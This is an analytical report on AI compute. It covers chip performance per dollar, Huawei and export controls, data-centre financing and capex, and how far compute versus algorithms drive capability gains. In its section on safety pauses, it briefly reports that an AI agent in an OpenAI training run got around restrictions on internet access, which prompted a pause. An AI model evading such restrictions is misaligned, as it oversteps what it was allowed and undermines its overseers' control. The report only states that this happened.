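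Lower precision accounts for little of the increase because of how Epoch AI defines performance:

performance = operations per second × bits per number.

A chip that does twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16 gets the same score for both. The GB300 scores higher at 4 bits than at 8 because it is more than twice as fast. At a price of about $40,000, its score in the table implies 3.6 times the performance of an H100, although its 8-bit speed is 2.5 times as high, so Epoch AI seems to have used the 4-bit speed. Counting the GB300 at 8 bits would reduce the rise in performance per dollar over the whole period from 2.5-fold to about 2.1-fold, so roughly a fifth of the growth rate came from 4-bit arithmetic. Developers who can use shorter numbers gain more than this measure shows.

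Buyers' quarterly spending also rose about 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, and the performance sold per quarter rose about 40-fold, or 5.3 doublings. Four of those doublings came from higher spending and 1.3 from more performance for the money.

Inference capacity can grow much more from one generation of chips to the next than peak speed does. Epoch AI's model gives a GB300 eight times the capacity of an H200 for running agents, according to iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The model assumes that each agent has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory, so its estimates are higher for chips with large, fast memory and quick links to other chips. In a test with the language model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half the calculated throughput. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, to have only 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300.

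### Chips from Google and Amazon

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips with help from companies such as Broadcom and Marvell. They pay the cost of production plus their partners' margin, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's much larger margin. This makes the TPU and Trainium2 look better in the table than they would to an outside customer, who also pays Google or Amazon a margin.

Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) cites a forecast that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. Custom-chip shipments would grow 45% that year, compared with 16% for chips that companies like Nvidia sell to anyone. According to Epoch AI, Google had more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of its TPUs.

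Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. Amazon's purchases are smaller. Trainium2 accounted for about 2% of the spending Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025 and about 4% of the performance. Epoch AI bases its count of Trainium2 chips mainly on a disclosure by Amazon, supplemented by analysts' estimates and information about large sites.

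Google used to keep its TPUs in its own data centres, where customers could rent them, but it now also sells them to other companies. Anthropic has arranged to use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. The bank Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPUs in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*.

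Competition from TPUs may already have lowered Nvidia's prices. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before installing any TPUs, because it could threaten to buy them instead. That figure comes from SemiAnalysis's own cost model, and outsiders can't check the contracts. Custom chips do less to relieve the shortage of parts, because TSMC makes the processors for all the large American cloud companies as well as for Nvidia, and their chips need the same packaging and HBM.

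### Export controls and Huawei

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

Chinese buyers also get less for their money. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the American limits, and customers spent about $18 billion on it in 2024 and 2025. It offered only a third of an H100's performance per dollar, although its fast memory narrowed the gap for inference. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT. At that price, it would score about 0.66 on the scale of the table above, roughly what a buyer of Nvidia's A100 got in early 2023.

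SMIC, China's leading processor manufacturer, can't buy EUV machines, so it has to use light of a longer wavelength and expose the finest layers several times, which is slower and creates more chances for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

Defects make large dies especially expensive for SMIC. If defects occur at random, the share of dies without any is

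e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area).

With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, for example, 26% of 665 mm² dies would be free of defects, compared with 45% of 400 mm² dies. This is probably why Huawei moved from the larger size in its Ascend 910C to the smaller one in the 950. But the 950 has only half the 8-bit speed of an H100, while the 910C counts as 0.76 H100-equivalents.

Memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI estimates its 2026 production from the memory available for each type.

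| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese, instead of HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM that Huawei stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

These 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than half of the TPU capacity that Broadcom shipped in one quarter. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of the estimates. With only Chinese HBM, it would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. By then China should have much more HBM, and Huawei's slower processors would be a larger problem than its memory supply.

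The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping the controls. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing capacity than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures support this, as that many H200s would be more than three times Huawei's output in 2026. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably hoped to sell in China. But in September 2026, ITPro's *Huawei is positioning itself as a viable alternative* found that no new supply of advanced Nvidia or AMD chips was reaching China.

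Critics of the controls argue that they help Huawei by giving it customers. DeepSeek, for example, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to TechNode (2026). That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Money from extra customers may help pay for later factories, but extra orders can't raise Huawei's output much for now because it already has more than it can fill. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company lacked the capacity to meet demand even in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

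### How large is Huawei's Horinger site?

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

Using Epoch AI's cooling-equipment method, the researchers estimated that four buildings had 286 megawatts of IT power. Estimates based on the site's substation and backup generators were similar, at 304 and 230 megawatts respectively, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The researchers concluded that three buildings were operating, partly because coloured ghost images of cooling fans showed that the blades were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the area, which leaves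 170 megawatts in operation.

Cottier and Bye assumed that each building contained the mix of chips Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. The 90% interval for the site's capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The 7% figure also uses the earlier estimate of 1.11 million for Colossus 2. Horinger has about 5% of the later estimate of 1.475 million, and the top of its range is just under 10%.

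Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another site in the region at 123,000 H100-equivalents and projects 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. That site's chips may belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

Horinger needs about 2,100 watts for each H100-equivalent, 2.5 times as much as Colossus 2. China can build and power large sites, but it gets much less computing from them with Huawei's chips.

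### Evidence of smuggled chips

Trade records suggest that some Nvidia chips reach China despite the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs records can differ because two countries classify or value the same goods differently, so the gap alone doesn't prove smuggling. Assuming that an H100 costs $26,000 and that a complete server costs 1.64 times as much as its chips, a gap consisting entirely of H100 servers would represent about 75,000 H100s, nearly as much computing capacity as Horinger.

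## Money, 2024–2026

A data centre with one gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion to build and fill with chips, according to Epoch AI's current cost model. Servers and the network between them account for $26 billion, and the building, land and utility works for $12 billion. Young Liu, chairman of the server maker Foxconn, puts the cost at $47 billion for a gigawatt of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. His total includes $32 billion for 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, so hardware is about two-thirds of the cost in both estimates.

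Some of the cheapest parts of a data centre can delay all the rest. The brokerage Bernstein, quoted in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, estimates that transformers make up about 5% of the total cost, and generators and turbines about 6%. A developer who waits two years for a transformer may have tens of billions of dollars tied up in the rest of the project.

### Why short-lived chips matter

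The owner pays most of the cost before the site earns anything. The share of the purchase price that equipment has to earn each year is

r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n),

where r is the yearly return that investors require and n the number of years the equipment lasts. Epoch AI uses 24% a year for servers and networks and 13% for buildings. The table applies these rates to a one-gigawatt site.

| Item | Price | Cost per year |
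|---|---|---|
| Servers and network | $26 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Building, land and utility works | $12 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity | – | $0.6 billion |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and water | – | $0.3 billion |

These rounded figures add up to $8.7 billion a year, slightly more than Epoch AI's total of $8.5 billion. Electricity accounts for only about 7% of the total, so an owner loses far more by leaving chips idle than by paying a high price for power.

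At a required return of 8%, $26 billion of equipment has to earn $2.3 billion a year if it lasts 30 years, as parts of a railway or power station might, $6.5 billion if it lasts five years, and $10.1 billion if it lasts three. If there aren't enough customers for the first ten years, a railway still has its track and tunnels, while the owner of an AI site still has the building and power connection but has to replace two-thirds of the original investment.

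It is uncertain how long AI chips will remain worth running. Epoch AI calculates that the whole site would cost about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion a year if it lasted seven. Newer chips do more work per dollar, which lowers the value of old ones, but a shortage can keep old ones profitable. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. That spring, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Some of the chips in Colossus 1 were well over a year old.

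### Capital expenditure, 2024–2027

Capital expenditure (capex) is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Forecasters' totals for the "hyperscalers" differ partly because they include different companies. The table's 2024 figures come from the Belfer Center at Harvard, and the companies' 2026 plans come from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. The 2025 figure is from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The forecasts are from the credit-rating agencies Moody's, as reported in Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027*, and S&P Global Ratings, in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027*.

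| Year | Companies | Capex |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Amazon ($86 billion), Alphabet ($53 billion), Microsoft ($45 billion), Meta ($39 billion) | $222 billion |
| 2025 | Not named, probably the same four and Oracle | $416 billion |
| 2026, companies' plans | Amazon ($220 billion), Alphabet ($195–205 billion), Microsoft ($170 billion), Meta ($135–145 billion) | $720–740 billion |
| 2026, Moody's | The same four, Oracle and CoreWeave | $800 billion |
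| 2027, Moody's | The same six | Over $1 trillion |
| 2027, S&P | The same four, Oracle and SpaceX | Over $1.3 trillion |

Vanguard's 2026 figure, $777 billion, is higher than the other four companies' plans, so its series probably includes Oracle. The two forecasts for 2027 disagree less than they seem to, because most of the difference is SpaceX's planned spending. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus sites that year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

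Some of this money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Epoch AI counts more narrowly and finds that investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its share before the AI boom.

Forecasts have repeatedly been too low. In January 2026 Moody's expected its six companies to invest $500 billion in data centres that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Data centers will need $3 trillion through 2030, Moody’s says* (2026). Its latest figure for their 2026 capex is 60% higher. The trillion dollars forecast for 2027 would be an increase of only 25%, far less than in either of the two previous years, so that forecast may also be too low.

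### From cash flow to borrowing

Large technology companies used to pay for data centres out of operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that capital expenditure (capex) at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown 70% a year since 2023, while operating cash flow had grown 23% a year. The ratio of capex to cash flow therefore rose 38% a year (1.70/1.23 = 1.38). At that rate, a company that spent half its cash flow on capex would be spending all of it about two years later. Epoch AI projected that the five companies' combined capex would overtake their cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

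That projection was accurate. From January to September, the five companies spent $556.9 billion and took in $542.9 billion, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over. Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. The table compares them with third-quarter free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

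| Company | Projected date for capex to pass cash flow | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Alphabet reached the crossover two quarters early and Meta four quarters early. A single quarter can mislead, however. Alphabet, for example, paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up stocks of TPUs to sell. Suppliers delivered some of Microsoft's data-centre capacity late, which cut its spending to about $5 billion below plan and made its result look better.

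All four companies still reported profits. Accountants spread the cost of a server over its expected life, so most of what a company spends in 2026 will reduce its profits in later years. The five companies in Epoch AI's comparison have also cut payments to shareholders, buying back $13.6 billion of their own shares in the first nine months of 2026, down from $81.8 billion a year earlier. Further cuts to buybacks would save little, so the companies have to cover any further shortfall with cash reserves, new shares or debt.

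Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling shares and other securities, and Meta announced plans for $95 billion. In 2026, companies worldwide sold $368 billion of investment-grade bonds to pay for AI, according to JPMorgan figures in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026). JPMorgan expects these sales to reach $450 billion in 2027.

#### Commitments outside the debt figures

Debt totals leave out much of what the companies have promised to pay. Moody's calculates that in mid-2026 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had about $770 billion of adjusted debt and $2.8 trillion of commitments, most of which are not included in the debt figure. About $1 trillion of the commitments are data-centre leases that have not yet begun.

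A company records a lease as a liability when it gets the use of the building, so a lease on an unfinished data centre appears only in the notes to its accounts. The builder may already have borrowed against the promised rent. The company has to pay that rent even if it no longer needs the site when it opens. The $2.8 trillion is spread over many years, so adding it to the debt would exaggerate what the companies owe now, but it limits how quickly they could cut spending if demand fell.

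### The Anthropic case

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since provided or committed nearly the whole sum. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the contracts and concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers.

Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The rent repays the lenders, who can claim the machines if payments stop. Broadcom, which benefits when more TPUs are sold, would then cover most of the lenders' remaining losses on part of the debt.

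| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Five other projects borrowed $15.2 billion for buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings, in one case for an initial ten years, and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. These loans come to $10.6 billion per gigawatt, close to the $12 billion in Epoch AI's cost model.

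The B debt is the best evidence that investors will lend against Anthropic's own prospects. They lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, but that was only 13% of the money for chips. They also charged 2.75 percentage points more than on the A2 debt. Part of that difference compensates them for being repaid last, so Broadcom's support accounts for less than 2.75 points.

It is less clear that lenders would finance programmes many times larger. Broadcom and its financial partners want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. Broadcom's exposure to the first deal is capped at $29 billion, so 20 deals on the same terms would expose it to as much as $580 billion, less whatever customers had already repaid. A fall in demand for AI could also leave Anthropic unable to pay, lower the resale value of the machines and hurt Broadcom's own business all at once.

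Smaller companies may already find it harder to raise money. According to an article in The Information, the main bottleneck is capital rather than computing. The article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which mainly rent out AI chips and have much weaker finances than Google. Epoch AI's conclusion can be true for a developer backed by Google and Broadcom even if finance limits companies without such partners.

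### Will revenue cover the cost?

Revenue has grown much faster than lenders could have counted on. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. In the third quarter, revenue rose 39% at Amazon's cloud business and 48% at Microsoft's Azure, and doubled at Google's cloud business. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says the company's cloud capacity for 2027 is "largely" sold out (DCD, *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims*).

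Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet plan to spend about $590 billion in 2026. If all of it went into AI sites at $38 billion per gigawatt, they would add 15.5 gigawatts, which would cost $132 billion a year to own and run. Their combined cloud revenue was $39 billion higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, equivalent to $157 billion over a full year. By this rough calculation, revenue growth about covers the cost of the new sites. If the chips last only three years, the cost rises to $202 billion a year, well above revenue growth.

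The comparison is crude. Cloud revenue also has to cover staff and older equipment, and Google's includes sales of TPUs. Some of the new capacity, however, improves advertising and search instead of earning cloud revenue. A more serious problem is that part of the growth comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, in which the same cloud companies have invested. Moody's calls this a circular system, according to NOWnews' *穆迪示警AI燒錢！科技巨頭明年豪砸1兆美元 走向「重資產時代」*. This money counts as revenue, but it can keep flowing only while investors supply more or customers outside the circle pay more.

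The research company Gartner is more pessimistic. It warned in October 2026 that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could face impairment by 2030 if investment continues at its current pace, according to Asianet Newsable. A company records an impairment when it no longer expects an asset to earn back its value in the accounts. The chips may still work, and their users may even benefit from lower prices, but the owners have lost money. Gartner argues that businesses and consumers will not spend enough on AI to make all the planned investment profitable. It also expects more than 80% of specialised AI cloud companies to lose their independence by 2030.

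Gartner's revenue forecast may be too low. It expects customers to spend $51 billion on generative AI models in 2027, barely more than the annualised revenue of Anthropic alone in May 2026. Gartner counts agents and other AI software separately, so some of Anthropic's sales may belong in those categories. Gartner's warning also depends on investment continuing at the current pace, and companies that saw poor returns would probably cut back before 2030.

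Moody's expects no weakening of demand in 2027 and thinks most of the largest companies can carry more debt. It worries that higher financing costs could eventually slow spending, especially at weaker companies. Interest rates alone seem unlikely to stop the largest. Raising the required return from 8% to 10% would add about $0.35 billion to the yearly cost of a gigawatt's servers and network over a five-year life, while cutting that life to three years would add $3.6 billion a year. For a weak borrower, the greater danger is that no one will refinance a loan when it falls due. Moody's expects many loans to fall due between 2027 and 2029, according to The Standard's *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says*.

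S&P expects all six companies in its analysis to spend more than they take in during 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. In its models, it generally assumes that revenue will accelerate in 2028 while capital spending grows more slowly.

### The end of the headroom

OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than the world's computing capacity because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million of these and Anthropic probably a little over a million, so together they used 15–20%. Even with SpaceXAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta included, the share was probably below half. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other companies' work.

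In an illustration from May 2026, Epoch AI starts the two companies at 20% and assumes that their capacity grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. After t years their share is

20% × (4/3)^t,

which is 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. It would reach 100% after 5.6 years.

From then on, the two companies could grow fourfold a year only if the world's capacity did. New capacity equals spending multiplied by performance per dollar, which has recently improved 1.49-fold a year, so spending would have to rise 4/1.49, or about 2.7-fold, every year. If performance per dollar improved by 30% a year, as Epoch AI assumed in May, spending would have to rise 3.1-fold. Spending that started at $1 trillion in 2027 and grew 2.7-fold a year would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be possible only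 if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

The threefold growth of world capacity is the least secure assumption. By the same arithmetic, it requires spending to double every year in the long run, and few forecasters expect that. JPMorgan predicts that AI capex will nearly double in 2027, to $1.4 trillion, and then level off. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's chart is for hyperscaler capex of $1.1 trillion in 2027 and $1.1–1.2 trillion a year until 2030.

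The next table uses this consensus instead of threefold growth. It assumes that the capacity sold in 2026 was 2.5 times that of 2025, that later sales follow hyperscaler spending, and that performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year.

| End of year | Two companies' share if world capacity grows threefold a year | Share if spending follows the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 20% |
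| 2026 | 27% | 30% |
| 2027 | 36% | 52% |
| 2028 | 47% | Over 100%, so impossible |
| 2030 | 84% | – |

On the consensus path, the two companies would run out of room to increase their share of the world's computing capacity during 2028, about two and a half years earlier than in Epoch AI's illustration. In practice, increasing their share would become difficult sooner, because other customers hold long contracts for much of that capacity, Google and Meta need chips for their own services, and rival developers are also trying to expand their share.

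The two companies' computing capacity may also grow more slowly than fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and had reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, while OpenAI's was growing threefold. Spending is an imperfect guide to capacity because both rental prices and chips have changed. OpenAI has forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, and its computing capacity somewhat faster. If both companies' capacity grew threefold a year, their share on the consensus path would be only about 45% at the end of 2028.

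Companies that already held most of the world's computing capacity could keep growing, but no faster than the world total. On the consensus path, that total would grow about 1.9-fold in 2028 and more slowly after that.

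## What more computing capacity implies for AI capability

One training run on the whole of Colossus 2 could be far larger than any known run. The site has about 1.475 million H100-equivalents. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they would perform

(1.475 × 10⁶) × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

A training run of about 10²⁸ FLOP at SpaceXAI's existing site would use 20 times as much compute as Grok 4 and about ten times the newspaper figure for GPT-6 Astra. With 16-bit arithmetic and the 21% utilisation of the Beam run, the total would be 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, still five times Grok 4's. The calculation assumes that SpaceXAI could network all the buildings for one job. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in the spring of 2027, so this one site could in principle sustain that growth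 until then.

### Why developers divide their capacity

Developers don't have to use a site this way, and most have good reasons not to. SpaceXAI rents part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. OpenAI used about half of its capacity in 2025 to serve users, and final training runs took about 10% of its research and development spending in 2024. If both shares applied in the same year, final runs would get about 5% of its capacity. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 5% of that would provide about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year for the final runs of all its new models, roughly twice the reported total for GPT-6 Astra.

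In 2026 developers also held back some training for safety reasons. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning of models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI announced a further pause in September, covering its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access. Short pauses hardly affect the long-term record, because compute that grows fivefold a year grows by only about 6% in two weeks.

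### A common scale for capability

Moravec and Cotra tried to calculate how much computing a machine with human abilities would need. Researchers can now measure how the abilities of real models have changed as training compute has grown, but they need a scale that covers models from several years, because most tests are too hard for old models or too easy for new ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which they applied to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that

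expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))),

where each model has one capability and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

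The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so it doesn't assume a link between compute and capability. But it reduces each model to a single capability score, and the benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Anthropic's models did better on a coding benchmark than their scores predicted, and worse on one that used images.

### Separating compute from algorithms

To separate the causes of progress, Ho and colleagues use a second formula:

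capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

The constant k measures how much a model gains from more compute when nothing else changes. The term b covers everything else, which the researchers call algorithmic quality. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta used the same methods and data for models of different sizes. The average k was 0.168.

The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year. Algorithmic improvements, measured by b, account for 0.30 of that, and growth in training compute accounts for the other 0.25 or so, slightly less than half. Gaining 0.30 units from compute alone would take about six times as much compute each year (e^(0.297/0.168)), so algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year.

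The estimate of algorithmic progress is very sensitive to k, which measures how much extra compute improves capability. Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12, which implies that algorithms improve 20-fold a year, while Llama 2 gives 0.20, which implies a fourfold improvement. A lower k implies faster algorithmic progress because algorithms must explain more of the gain in capability if extra compute explains less.

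"Algorithms" is also a loose name for b, which includes better training data and extra inference. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 units and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a difference equal to a year of progress at the leading edge, although GPT-5 very likely used less training compute. GPT-5 got its score at the high reasoning setting, so part of the gain comes from extra inference, which users pay for.

A developer can also partly make up for a weaker model by using more inference compute to run more copies of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines older estimates of this trade-off. Its figures imply that a model one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can do as much work as its predecessor could with 16–35% more inference compute.

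### How fast algorithms improve

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year from 2012 to 2023. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reach a similar figure in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), using time horizons measured by the research organisation METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. From the growth of time horizons and training compute, Whitfill and colleagues infer that algorithmic efficiency improved 3.5-fold a year, including gains from post-training.

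*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety group, gives much higher figures. It tracks the models that reached a given score with the least training compute up to that time, and so measures how little compute a developer needs to catch up with a level that someone else has already reached.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
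|---|---|---|
| Earlier Ho study | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All training, from time horizons | 3.5× (1.9–37×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6× (1–50×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best algorithms for their date | 9× (3–40×) |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

Matching the leading models is probably easier than advancing them. A developer can train a small model on text from a larger one without counting the larger model's compute. Developers may also have tuned later models to well-known tests, which would exaggerate the improvement. The low estimates are therefore a better guide to how far algorithms advance the leading models, and the high ones to how soon other developers can match them. MIRI's author expects about 20-fold progress in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

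### Gains that appear only at large scale

A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress may be misleading even for the leading models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the earlier Ho study implied for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with modern methods, replaced those methods with older ones, and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same loss.

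Most of the tested changes each gave less than a twofold gain. They included the move from the LSTM, an older network that processes text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Together the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways to split text into tokens brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

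The researchers attribute most of the gap to scale. They found that a transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's as compute grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to compute^−0.10 for a transformer and compute^−0.08 for an LSTM. To match a transformer that uses compute C, the LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.10/0.08), or C^1.25. The transformer's compute advantage grows as C^0.25, so a hundredfold increase in compute makes that advantage 3.2 times as large. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one.

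| Change | Estimated gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Does the gain depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | Yes |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | Yes |
| Other changes counted | 2.6× | No |
| Total | 3,360× | 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale |

This total corresponds to 2.1-fold progress a year. The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the researchers had to extrapolate to training runs that use roughly 100,000 times more compute. They may also have missed better settings for the LSTMs, and they tested nothing invented after 2023. The finding that some gains grow with scale is better supported than the figure of 352.

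The apparent rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline architecture. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a mixture-of-experts transformer needs about half the compute of an ordinary transformer at any size. A series of ever larger models with this design shows no algorithmic progress when measured against ordinary transformers, but improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because each model is larger than the one before.

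If much of algorithmic progress works like this, slower growth in compute would reduce the gains both from compute itself and from algorithms that pay off only at large scale. Such algorithms would also be harder to discover, since a small test might not reveal their advantage.

### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

The leading ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, and the formula with ln(training compute) predicts that such growth will raise the index steadily.

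The size of compute's contribution is harder to establish. Cunningham and colleagues report that, across all the models for which Epoch AI has data, the score rises by about 6.5 points for every unit increase in ln(compute). Fivefold annual growth in compute would then add 6.5 × ln 5, or 10.5 points a year, three-quarters of the total. But models with more compute are usually also newer. Their developers had better algorithms, more data and larger research staffs, which grew two- to threefold a year at the leading companies, so the estimate for compute includes some of the effects of these changes. The Llama families avoid this problem because Meta changed little except the amount of compute. Their average k implies that compute accounts for slightly less than half of the progress.

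Greater capability also leads to more compute, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Companies with good models would therefore tend to have more compute even if compute had no effect on capability.

The best models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so growth in training compute alone can't explain the faster pace seen with reasoning models. The Llama comparison shows that more compute improves a model when the methods stay the same, but models can also improve considerably without more compute, as GPT-5 did.

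### Forecasts for a slowdown in compute

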